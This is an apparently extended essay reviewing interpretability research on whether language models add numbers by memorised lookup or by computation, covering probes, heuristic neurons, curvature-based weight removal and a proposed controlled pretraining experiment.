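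So the units neurons seem to hold the last digit of the sum, separately from its other digits and from the carry. Looking up whole sums in a table would not require this. The model could still be using a table if it first retrieves 578 and then writes it out digit by digit, in which case the exchange would have altered a finished answer. The experiment can't exclude this because it replaced activity in ten layers at once, from 15 to 24. A better test would exchange the neurons only in the first few of these layers, before the sum is available.

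The result confirms that models can handle the last digit separately, but it counts against the idea that they combine it with a single estimate of the sum's size. A model that combined an estimate near 578 with a last digit of 2 should favour 582, which is 4 away, over 572, which is 6 away. The smaller Llama model leaned towards 572, as if it had fixed the 7 in the tens place separately. This is modest evidence, because an estimate a few units too low would also favour 572. Llama and Claude may also add differently, or three-digit sums may need more than one estimate.

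Baeumel and colleagues found that addition and subtraction use largely different neurons. Of the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, the two operations shared 19 percent for the units digit and 9 percent for the tens digit. The sets of neurons are therefore used for many pairs of numbers, but not for every kind of arithmetic. Many of the neurons look like the rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe. For example, the units set included a neuron for even answers, and the hundreds set included one for answers from 900 to 999.

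### What a probe can read

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as whether a sum has a carry, from a network's activations. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained a separate linear probe on each of the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using the activations at the last position before the answer.

The probes first detected the form of the problem, for example whether both operands were the same number. For four-digit numbers, this worked almost perfectly by layer 14. The carries became readable at about layer 14, and almost perfectly so by layer 19. Accuracy for the sum followed much the same course, rising steeply around layer 16. Accuracy for the sum's individual digits became high and stable only in the last few layers. In a separate test of 1,000 sums, the correct answer first became the most likely token between layers 23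 and 31.

Yan interprets this sequence as a sign of computation rather than rote memory. But a linear probe could work out the carry itself. If the vector contains the last digits 6 and 9 separately, the probe can give each digit a weight equal to its value, add the weights and check whether the total is more than 9. This calculation is linear, and the probe can learn it from its training examples. The probe would then indicate a carry even if the network only used the digits to find an entry in a table.

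The timing fits this possibility. Baeumel and colleagues found that attention brings the operands to the last position of the same Llama model in layers 15 and 16, just as the carry and the sum become readable. If the network builds the sum from the individual digits, it is also odd that they appear late, although they may be present earlier in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Probes can even find the correct digit when the model writes the wrong one. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit per token, and 86.3 percent of its digits were correct. Wen and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer to predict the correct digit instead of the model's own output. Replacing the model's digit with the probe's corrected about 32 percent of the wrong digits. In those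 cases, the last layer's vector contained enough information for the right answer, but the model had not used it properly.

The interventions described above test whether a quantity affects the answer. When the filters removed the slow waves, the answers were no longer about the right size, and when the researchers swapped the units neurons, the last digit often changed. Probes can help identify which quantities are worth changing, but a quantity that a probe can decode may have no effect on the answer.

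### A carry that comes in degrees

Wen and colleagues also propose a partial result between an estimate of size and an ordinary carry. They plotted the last layer's vectors in two dimensions and found ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. The vectors within each cluster were grouped by the carry into the column, which can be 0, 1 or 2 when three numbers are added. Vectors with the same column total before the carry formed a chain from one cluster to the next. For example, if the digits in a column add up to 3, the chain passes through the clusters for 3, 4 and 5 as the carry goes from 0 to 2.

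Between the clusters, the vectors were arranged by a quantity that Wen and colleagues call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding it down gives the carry, 1. The potential for the tens column of 36 + 59 is 1.5.

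They suggest that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds it down. If the error has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(wrong carry) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(x) is the probability that a normal variable is more than x standard deviations above its mean. The best fit to the model's errors was σ = 0.05. At a potential of 0.5, the formula predicts practically no mistakes. It predicts about 2 percent at 0.9 and 16 percent at 0.95. The observed error rates did rise sharply near whole numbers, and the curve fitted them reasonably well (R² = 0.80).

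This would also explain the carrying errors that Bie and colleagues found in much larger models. When two numbers are added, a column total of 9 puts the potential between 0.9 and 1.1, and a total of 10 puts it between 1.0 and 1.2. The larger models went wrong in these columns, which are the closest to the point where the carry changes.

Qwen3, like Claude in its path for rough size, relies on an approximate quantity that is usually, but not always, accurate enough. But Wen and colleagues connect this quantity to each column's carry, whereas the helix needs no carry. Tokenization may explain the difference, because Qwen3 has to write the answer one digit at a time from the left, while GPT-J writes 95 as one token. Tokenization also limits what we can learn from the study about a single pass, since a ten-digit answer takes at least ten passes.

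To test whether the potential affects the answer, Wen and colleagues moved vectors in the last layer from the cluster for digit 4 with carry 1 towards the cluster for digit 5 with carry 2. The model's preference shifted from 4 to 5, and vectors near the boundary had to be moved less. However, the two clusters differ in the digit the model is about to write as well as in the carry. Moving a vector towards those that produce a 5 should make a 5 more likely, even if the network never represented a carry.

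To repair the answers, they calculated the digit to write from the outputs of two probes, one for the last digit of the column total and one for the potential. This gave an accuracy of 86.7 percent, hardly better than the model's own. Accuracy rose to 96.0 percent when they replaced the probe's carry with the true one, but only to 90.5 percent when they replaced the probe's column total instead. The model therefore seems to make fewer errors in adding up a column than in estimating the carry. But the comparison measures what probes can read from the last layer, and nobody has yet shown that changing the potential in an earlier layer changes the digit.

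## Neurons that each cover part of the addition table

Partial results such as the last digit or the rough size of a sum involve many neurons. Nikankin and colleagues examined what each neuron contributes by itself in Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J. They concluded that these models use a large collection of simple rules, each applying to part of the addition table, rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation.

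The researchers used bare prompts such as "226 - 68 =" for the four basic operations, with operands from 0 to 300 and no solved examples. Both operands and the answer had to be single tokens, which limited answers to about 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in Pythia and GPT-J. They kept only prompts that the model got right, in order to find the parts responsible for correct answers. Both Llama models got 97 percent of the additions right, but Pythia got 30 percent and GPT-J 23 percent, so the results for these two older models describe a minority of sums.

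### How few neurons are enough

To test whether the attention heads and MLP layers that they had found by activation patching (the "circuit") explain the model's answers, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with their averages over all arithmetic prompts. They then calculated its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(model) − N(nothing))

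N is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. N(model) is 1 because the intact model answers these prompts correctly, and N(nothing) is the value of N when averages replace every component. The circuit in the smaller Llama model had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations.

A circuit can have a faithfulness of 0.96 on a problem it gets wrong, so this figure isn't the percentage of answers it gets right. Suppose N(nothing) is 0.5 and the circuit gives the correct answer, 158, a score of 24 but gives 157 a score of 24.5. N(circuit) is then 0.98 and the faithfulness is 0.96.

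Nikankin and colleagues next ranked the neurons in the second half of the network by their average effect on the answer. For each operation, they needed about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, to keep faithfulness high. That makes 3,200 neurons across 16 layers, too few for each of the 90,601 ordered pairs of operands from 0 to 300 to have its own neuron.

A neuron that stored a single sum would matter for at most one or two of the 100 prompts, so ranking neurons by average effect would miss it. The researchers would therefore have replaced any such neurons with averages, yet the model still did well on a separate set of prompts. I find this better evidence against a table of separate entries than any description of what the neurons do.

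The small number of neurons is not itself a sign of heuristics. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 of Llama 3.1's neurons were enough to choose between singular and plural verbs almost as well as the full model.

### Detectors and votes

Each neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, and applying the unembedding step to that vector shows which numbers' scores the neuron raises. One neuron in layer 24 of the smaller Llama model is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the scores of the correct answer, 158, and 30 wrong ones.

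Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into five types:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | The first operand leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | The result has a 5 in the tens place |
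| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | In subtraction, the neuron supports 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | The result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if it depends on both operands and supports the matching results. Neurons that depend on only one operand often support no sensible set of answers. One of these, in layer 16, is active when the first operand is small, and the numbers it supports most include 922, 169 and 322. The researchers think such indirect heuristics provide information for later layers.

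We can treat each direct heuristic as a vote for a set of numbers. Suppose that four rules apply to 226 − 68 and that their votes count equally:

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 5 in the tens place | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

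Only 158 gets all four votes, but 16 other numbers below 1,000 get three. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If each vote adds 2 points to the score, 158 is about seven times as likely as any other number, but there are so many others that its probability is only 14 percent. If each vote adds 5 points, its probability is 90 percent. A model can therefore answer reliably if many neurons with weak votes support overlapping sets of numbers.

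### Matching neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues identified the types from plots of when each neuron was active, then used a program to match neurons to specific rules. If a rule applies to k prompts, the program takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and counts how many fit the rule. For direct heuristics, it also factors in how strongly the neuron supports the correct answer. An overlap of at least 60 percent counts as a match. By this standard, 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

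The 91 percent includes both strong and weak matches. About half of all first operands are even, so a neuron unrelated to even numbers would still overlap with the rule "the first operand is even" by about 50 percent. The chance overlap with a rule for one particular remainder after division by 15 would be only about 7 percent. The program also had many rules to choose from, including 83 possible remainders for each operand and for the result. It would help to know how many neurons with no effect on arithmetic also match a rule.

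A neuron's label can be correct but incomplete. For example, one neuron matched the rule for differences divisible by 8, but the ten numbers it supports most, including 96, 192 and 288, are all divisible by 16.

### Removing the matching neurons

If the rules describe what the neurons do, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly affect the problems to which it applies. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for each rule in turn. From a starting point of 95 percent, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that matched the rule and by less on other problems. They say it did not fall further because other rules still support the correct answer, and because some neurons are inactive on problems where their rule applies, so removing them there makes no difference.

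This pattern of damage is also evidence against the model using a table whose entries are each spread over an arbitrary set of neurons. If it did, removing the neurons for results between 150 and 180 would damage all kinds of problems about equally.

In a second test, Nikankin and colleagues used each problem's operands and correct answer to find the rules that applied to it, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every checkpoint they studied.

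This test uses the correct answer to choose which neurons to remove, so it tends to remove those that support 158. Removing them should make 158 less likely however the model obtained the answer. The test confirms that the labels identify relevant neurons, but it doesn't rule out that the model activates them through some other procedure.

### Failures and training

A model that adds by combining many simple rules could fail because too few rules apply to a problem or because the rules that apply give the correct answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the smaller Llama model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The comparison measured support only for the correct answer. The model gives a wrong answer when that answer gets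 more support than the correct one, so the gap between the two would be a better measure.

Nikankin and colleagues contrast these failures with the robustness of a genuine algorithm. But a network that follows a general procedure could also make mistakes if its parts are noisy and the noise outweighs the signal, as Wen and colleagues suggest for carries.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the heuristics replaced an earlier method by examining copies of Pythia saved every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons developed gradually. At each stage, the neurons that were also in the final set provided on average 79 percent of the heuristics' total contribution. On their project page, the researchers argue that these results make another, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely.

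However, Pythia had already read about 48 billion tokens by step 23,000, the earliest copy that performed well, so an earlier phase of memorising remains possible. The finished model got only 30 percent of the additions and 4 percent of the subtractions right, so we would not expect to find a robust algorithm at any stage of training.

### One procedure seen in parts

A neuron that is active only for results between 150 and 180 must have an input that depends on the difference between the operands. It could get this input by weighting the size of the first operand positively and the size of the second negatively, which amounts to a rough subtraction. The label "result between 150 and 180" describes when the neuron is active but not how the network combined the operands.

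Rules for remainders can also form a complete procedure. Every number from 0 to 1,000 has a different combination of remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. We can subtract 68 from 226 using only these remainders:

| Divide by | Remainder of 226 | Remainder of 68 | Difference | Remainder of 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | −3, the same as 4 | 4 |
| 11 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
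| 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A network could have 31 detectors, one for each possible remainder of the result, with each active detector adding one vote to every number with that remainder. The correct answer would always get three votes and every other number at most two, so the network would never make a mistake. But if we looked at its neurons one at a time, we would see 31 separate heuristics.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that small networks trained on modular addition use an approximate version of this method. Each first-layer neuron is active for a set of possible answers that includes the correct one, and the network's algorithm consists of combining many of these partial rules to identify the correct answer.

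Pretrained models may be similar. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons could belong to the groups they found for the units, tens and hundreds digits, making them "a manifestation of modular arithmetic circuits, rather than an alternative to them". In their small qualitative study, a neuron's rule usually suited its group, but not every rule fits a digit. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found a multiplication neuron that is active when the operands or the product are divisible by 13, which can't be determined from any single digit.

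*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers found that when asked a question such as which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and later converts 14 into February. The addition uses 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that MLP layer, and the same neurons serve months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They form separate groups, each computing the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Individually, many of these neurons would probably count as remainder heuristics, but together they look like the parts of one procedure. They may not be the whole procedure, because Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the periodic signals tenfold to steer the model to another answer.

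A model can also have some of the parts needed for addition and still get sums wrong. The small Llama model in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* still failed on longer numbers after a probe's accuracy for the last digit of the sum had risen from 12.7 to 84.8 percent.

Nikankin and colleagues describe the mechanism as "a combination of many memorized rules", somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation. Training stores every rule a network learns in its parameters, including the trigonometric procedure that Nanda and colleagues found, so all of these rules are memorised in that sense. The number of problems a rule applies to is more informative than whether it is memorised. For example, the rule for results between 150 and 180 applies to 4,216 of the 45,451 subtractions with operands from 0 to 300 and a non-negative result.

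By this measure, the heuristics are a form of computation, but an unreliable one, because some neurons are inactive where their rules apply. A rule for results from 150 to 180 also doesn't help with larger ones, whereas a step in long addition works for any column.

A neuron that follows a general rule may also contribute to a memorised answer for a particular sum. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had learned an arithmetic task from data with some wrong answers. The models memorised these errors through what the paper calls outlier heuristics, in neurons whose activity otherwise stayed largely the same. When the researchers restored the activations from before the models memorised the errors, most of those errors disappeared and accuracy on new problems returned to 100 percent.

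### The same neurons for symbols, stories and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, use the same neurons when a calculation appears in symbols, in a word problem and in Python code. Accuracy varied widely with the format. The smallest model got 21 percent of the multiplications right in symbols, 48 percent in word problems and 73 percent in code.

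The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each format and looked for those near the top of all three lists. The lists overlapped most when they included the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers kept their normal activity, the models retained most of their performance on addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons damaged performance quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

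Naganna and colleagues then looked for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run to the failed one. These are the shares of wrong answers that this corrected in the largest model:

| Operation | From code to symbols | From word problems to symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Over 97% | Over 97% |
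| Multiplication | 80–85% | 80–85% |
| Division | Variable | About 90% |

Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost no errors. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit in each format and fails when its neurons are not in the right state.

The transfers show that the neurons support an answer in the same way in every format, but not how the model found it, because the copied activity comes from layers where the answer is already emerging. Copying the votes for 95 from a successful run should correct a failed one whether the model calculated 95 or retrieved it from a table. The method also includes transfers between problems with different operands, but the discussion of the results covers only matching operands and random neurons. If the transferred activity carries the answer, a transfer from 21 + 17 to 36 + 59 should make the model answer 38.

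Naganna and colleagues also labelled the shared neurons with Nikankin and colleagues' rule types. For addition in the largest model, 53.9 percent of these neurons had exactly the same rule types in all three formats, compared with about 5 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels. The average across the four operations was 30.6 percent. About four fifths of the labels for addition in symbols describe the result rather than an operand, so for most of them we still need to know how the network combined the operands.

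If a model had stored "36 + 59 = 95" only as text, it could not use that entry for a story about 36 stickers and 59 more. The shared neurons are therefore evidence against retrieval that depends on the wording. But a model could also extract the operands from any format and look up their sum in a single table, so sharing across formats is consistent with both a lookup table and a procedure.

Sharing neurons across formats also makes it harder to show that a sum is new to a model. If all formats train the same neurons, a model could learn 36 + 59 from a story or a line of code and use it when the sum appears in symbols. To withhold the sum from training, an experiment would have to remove it in every format.

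## Removing the weights used for recitation

Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on arithmetic. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead removed weights that a language model relies on to repeat its training text word for word, then tested how this affected its other abilities. The model became much worse at arithmetic, and some readers took this as evidence that models look up sums in a table.

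### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

If we shift a trained model's weights a little in some direction, its loss usually rises. Near the lowest point of the loss, a shift of size t raises it by roughly

½ × c × t²

where c is the curvature in that direction. If c is large, a tiny shift spoils the predictions. If c is close to zero, the loss is flat in that direction, and the weights can move a long way with little effect.

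Earlier studies found high curvature on single examples that a network had memorised. Reciting a passage exactly depends on precise weights, so a small change to them can break it. Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over a large sample of text and find that it is low for the weights used for recitation.

Suppose the sample has 10,000 passages. One direction in the weights supports the recitation of a single passage, where its curvature is 100, and has no effect on the others. Its average curvature is 100 / 10,000 = 0.01. Another direction helps with the grammar of every passage and has a curvature of 1 on each, so its average is 1. The first direction has a much lower average even though its curvature on its own passage is 100 times higher. A low average therefore indicates that few inputs depend on a direction, whether it supports recitation or something else.

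### Splitting the weights into components

Like Ruis and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues could not calculate the full curvature of a large model. They used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix W separately. They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and recorded two things at each matrix: the inputs, and the gradients at its output, which measure how strongly the model's predictions react to small changes there. From these they calculated the main directions vⱼ of the inputs, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions uᵢ of the gradients, with strengths λᵢ. The matrix is then a sum of components:

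W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, where component (i, j) has a curvature of about λᵢ × μⱼ

Each component detects the pattern vⱼ in the input and adds uᵢ to the output, scaled by Cᵢⱼ. A component's curvature is high only if its pattern is strong in the sample and the model's predictions are sensitive to what the component adds.

The researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the highest until these made up at least 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. This can remove most of the components. Suppose the input directions have strengths 9 and 1 and the output directions 8 and 2. Multiplying these strengths gives the four components curvatures of 72, 18, 8 and 2. The first alone exceeds 60 percent of the total, so the edit removes the other three.

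They edited the MLPs in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which has 32 layers, and changed only the two matrices that determine how active each neuron is. They chose the layers and the cut-off by trying different settings on 500 passages that the model could recite, and kept another 500 for the final test.

A separate experiment with image classifiers supports the use of curvature to find memorised content. Merullo and colleagues gave a tenth of the training images random labels, which a network can only memorise. A similar edit reduced the share of these images that the network gave their random label from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, and raised the share it gave their true label from 10.5 to 66.5 percent. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

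### What the edited model could still do

In the final test, the researchers gave the language model 64 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. It did so for 99.9 percent of the passages before the edit and 3.4 percent afterwards. For famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the settings, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent.

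Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99 |
| Facts from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Recitation | 3–16 |

The mathematics tests included two-digit additions and subtractions, posed after five solved examples, and the word problems of GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model wrote the same steps and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. The original model then wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 260, while the edited model wrote 220.

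For comparison, Merullo and colleagues applied an existing method, BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of recited text to learn which individual weights to switch off. These are scores in percent:

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation of training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Recitation of historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
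| Arithmetic with several steps | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Advanced mathematics questions | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| Computer science questions | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

The curvature edit reduced the score on multi-step arithmetic to 40 percent of the original, well below the range for mathematics in the first table. *Bluesky Thread* (2025), a blog post about the result, suggests that a small error in one step causes errors in later steps. If each step were 74 percent as likely to succeed as before, a three-step calculation would be 41 percent as likely to succeed.

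The scores for logic are harder to compare with those for arithmetic because guessing can raise them much more. A model that guessed the value of every Boolean expression would be right half the time, and so would keep 65 percent of the original model's score, whereas guessing hardly helps with an exact number. But the edited model did better than the original on Boolean expressions, so guessing can't explain that result.

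General damage to the model can't fully explain the drop in arithmetic performance either. Both edits made the model worse at predicting ordinary text by similar amounts, but BalancedSubnet lowered most of the mathematics scores much less.

### The two explanations and the press

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic, though they say they can only speculate about the cause. A model of this size may have memorised the sums themselves, or exact calculation may need directions in the weights that few other inputs use. They add that the flat directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure, and cite the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described.

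Gülen (2025) reported the result less carefully in *New research shows AI logic survives even when its memory is erased*. He wrote that it may explain why models struggle with mathematics, "relying on memorized facts like '2+2=4' rather than computation". He quoted the researchers' two explanations but left out the opening words "This could be because", so a guess reads like a finding. Near the end, he does call the cause unclear.

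Goodfire's summary of its research, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, reports that a sum like 30 + 60 appears to use parts of the model that are also used for memorised sequences. It adds that this may be unsurprising, because people rely on multiplication tables for mental arithmetic.

The measurements don't establish that arithmetic and recitation use any of the same parts of the model. Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly different tasks activate the sharpest tenth and the flattest half of the directions in a layer. Arithmetic and recitation both relied more on the flat half than ordinary text did. But that half contains many directions, so both tasks could depend on it without using any of the same ones.

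The results for BalancedSubnet suggest limited overlap between the weights used for recitation and those used for arithmetic. It stopped the model from reciting almost any of the test passages from the training text, yet the model kept 90 percent of its score on GSM8K and 93 percent on multi-step arithmetic. However, the model could still recite 60 percent of the historical quotations, so stored sums might have survived too.

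Recitation and calculation are also hard to separate in the test passages. One passage is a list of numbers, each usually ten more than the last. The original model continued it with 157, 167, 177, 187, 197, 008, 018 and so on. The edited model wrote the same numbers up to 008, then 019, 029, 039, 049, 059 and 071. This counts as a failure to recite in the test, although the edited model was still mostly adding ten.

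### A calculator that ordinary text seldom uses

Suppose a model computed every sum correctly with a small set of components that did nothing else. If only one token in 10,000 required a sum, the average curvature of these components would be a ten-thousandth of their curvature on sums. In a memorised table of sums, the entry for one pair of two-digit numbers would be flatter still, by a factor of 8,100 if the model needed all pairs equally often. Both would look almost flat compared with components used for grammar in every sentence. An edit that removes flat components could therefore destroy the ability to compute sums as easily as a memorised table, so the loss of arithmetic doesn't favour either computation or retrieval as the explanation.

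Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* (May 2026) has since reported something like such a calculator. It describes a general-purpose addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, the layer where Feucht and colleagues found their addition neurons. However, the module is in a different model, and its curvature in ordinary text is unknown.

The position of the edit is also a problem, because late MLPs seemed to contain the answer rather than the operands in the models that Stolfo and colleagues studied. If OLMo 2 works similarly, it could finish the addition before layer 23 and then lose the result while converting it into scores for the possible tokens. The written steps in the sheep problem would look the same in that case too.

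The edit may not remove the memorised passages either. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traced memorisation through the training of Pythia models and found that its influence was spread across the whole model, with most of the learning in the lower layers. If that also holds for OLMo 2, an edit to layers 23 to 25 may mainly prevent the model from using what earlier layers have stored. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memories, and they expect that further training could bring them back.

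### Curvature in smaller networks

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the arithmetic test on another model. The closest follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026), studied small networks and did not test arithmetic. The networks were small enough for the researchers to calculate exactly each layer's Fisher information, the measure of curvature that K-FAC approximates.

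The researchers trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures and 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only about 45 of the highest-curvature directions in the first layer, the network was almost as accurate as before on ordinary pictures but classified fewer than 30 percent of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, no cut-off separated the noise images from the ordinary pictures. Whether curvature distinguishes memorised from general content can therefore depend on the layer.

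The result also depended on which data Bernstein and colleagues used to measure curvature. In a second experiment, a tenth of the ordinary pictures had wrong labels. In one of the later layers, the sharp directions separated memorised labels from general knowledge well when the researchers measured curvature only on correctly labelled pictures, but less well when they included the wrongly labelled ones.

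They also analysed a simple linear model that had r informative features and d features of pure noise, each with a variance of 1. With n training examples, an informative feature becomes mixed up with the noise if its variance is below

1 + √(d / (n − r))

With 100 noise features and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5. Removing flat directions then discards weak but useful features along with the noise. It can likewise discard a calculator that ordinary text seldom uses, although the linear model concerns features that are weak rather than rare. Bernstein and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to larger models.

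Because curvature depends on the sample of text, we could improve the arithmetic test by measuring curvature on text made up entirely of two-digit sums and again removing the flattest components. A calculator inside the model would contribute to every sum in that text, so its components should now have high curvature and remain after the edit. A stored answer for a single pair of numbers would contribute to very few of the sums, so its components should still be flat. A heuristic for operands ending in 6 and 9 would fall in between.

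### Which sums the edit damages

The overall drop in accuracy doesn't show which sums the model lost. Merullo and colleagues did look at individual kinds of facts. Accuracy on common ones, such as the largest city of a country, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78 percent. They ordered the facts only roughly by frequency, using a related measure from an earlier OLMo model. Still, we would expect this pattern if facts that many texts use have a higher average curvature than rare ones.

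They did not report the same comparison for sums. If the model stores a separate entry for each pair, it should still get common sums right more often than rare ones after the edit, even when we allow for how common and how easy the individual operands are. If every sum depends on the same mechanism, the frequency of the pair should make no further difference. The mistake on the sheep problem is weak evidence against separate entries, because 20 + 80 and 100 + 160 use round numbers and are probably fairly common, but one mistake in a sum of three numbers can't settle the question.

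We could also check whether the damage spreads to related sums. Suppose the edited model fails on 30 percent of the two-digit sums it used to get right, including 36 + 59. If the model stores each sum separately, it should still have only about a 30 percent chance of failing on 46 + 29, assuming the two sums are about equally common. If the edit damaged a part that handles the last digits 6 and 9, the two sums should tend to fail together, and the wrong answers should often have the wrong last digit. Damage to a general carrying step would instead affect only sums with a carry.

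Damage that spread in either way would be strong evidence against separate entries. Isolated failures would be weaker evidence for separate entries, because a slightly damaged procedure might fail only on sums where it was already unreliable. We can check for this by testing whether the sums the model gets wrong after the edit are those it was less confident about before.

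## An experiment that could decide the question

The eight kinds of experiment described so far each exclude some explanations and leave others open:

| Experiment | What it varies | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the training text | Nothing; it counts the test sums in the text | Stored sums, if the text covers far fewer than the model gets right | Sums written in other forms, and two-digit sums in general |
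| Comparing common and rare operands | How often a number occurs, as the text happens to have it | No account by itself | Whether common numbers are better remembered, easier or better represented |
| Longer numbers, new symbols, swapped operands | The form of the problem | Stored sums, if the model succeeds | What a failure means |
| Training on a known list | Which pairs the network sees | Stored sums, in that network | Whether pretraining has the same result |
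| Swapping operands inside the model | The internal state for one number | Answers tied to the text of the prompt | A table that the network consults with both operands |
| Changing partial results | The last digit, the rough size or the carry | A direct lookup of the whole sum, if the change comes early enough | How the network obtained the partial result |
| Switching off neurons | Which rules the network can use | A table with a separate neuron for each sum | Whether the rules are parts of one procedure |
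| Removing weights used for recitation | Weights that few texts depend on | No account so far | Whether the lost part was a table or a calculator |

A decisive experiment would need a model pretrained on ordinary text in which the researchers control every sum. They could then intervene in the model's calculation of a sum they know was not in that text.

The example below uses the 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 and withholds 500 of them. The predicted scores are only meant to show how much the accounts' predictions differ. They are based on simple assumptions, including that the model gets 98 percent of the sums in its training text right.

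### Withholding 500 sums

Every form of a withheld sum, including subtractions such as 95 − 59 = 36, would be hard to find in a web corpus. It is safer to remove as much arithmetic as possible and then add sums back from a known list. Zeng and colleagues' filter is a good start. A second filter could remove passages where the three numbers of a withheld sum appear close together, as digits or words.

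The researchers then add the other 9,500 sums in digits, words, stories and code. If each sum appears 1,000 times and takes about six tokens each time, they total about 57 million tokens, or 0.03 percent of a corpus of 210 billion.

Some information may still get through. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on memorisation, and their model completed 74.4 percent of the test passages word for word, although none of them appeared word for word in its training text. The model had presumably seen fragments or variants of them.

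The 500 withheld sums form two groups. The first has 300 scattered sums, made from 150 pairs of different numbers in both orders. The second has all 200 sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, including 36 + 59. For this group, the filter also has to remove longer sums that add 6 and 9 in any column. Even then, the second group is less securely withheld than the first, because a model can learn the same relation from text without any sums. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, the feature for last digits 6 and 9 was also active in a table of observation times.

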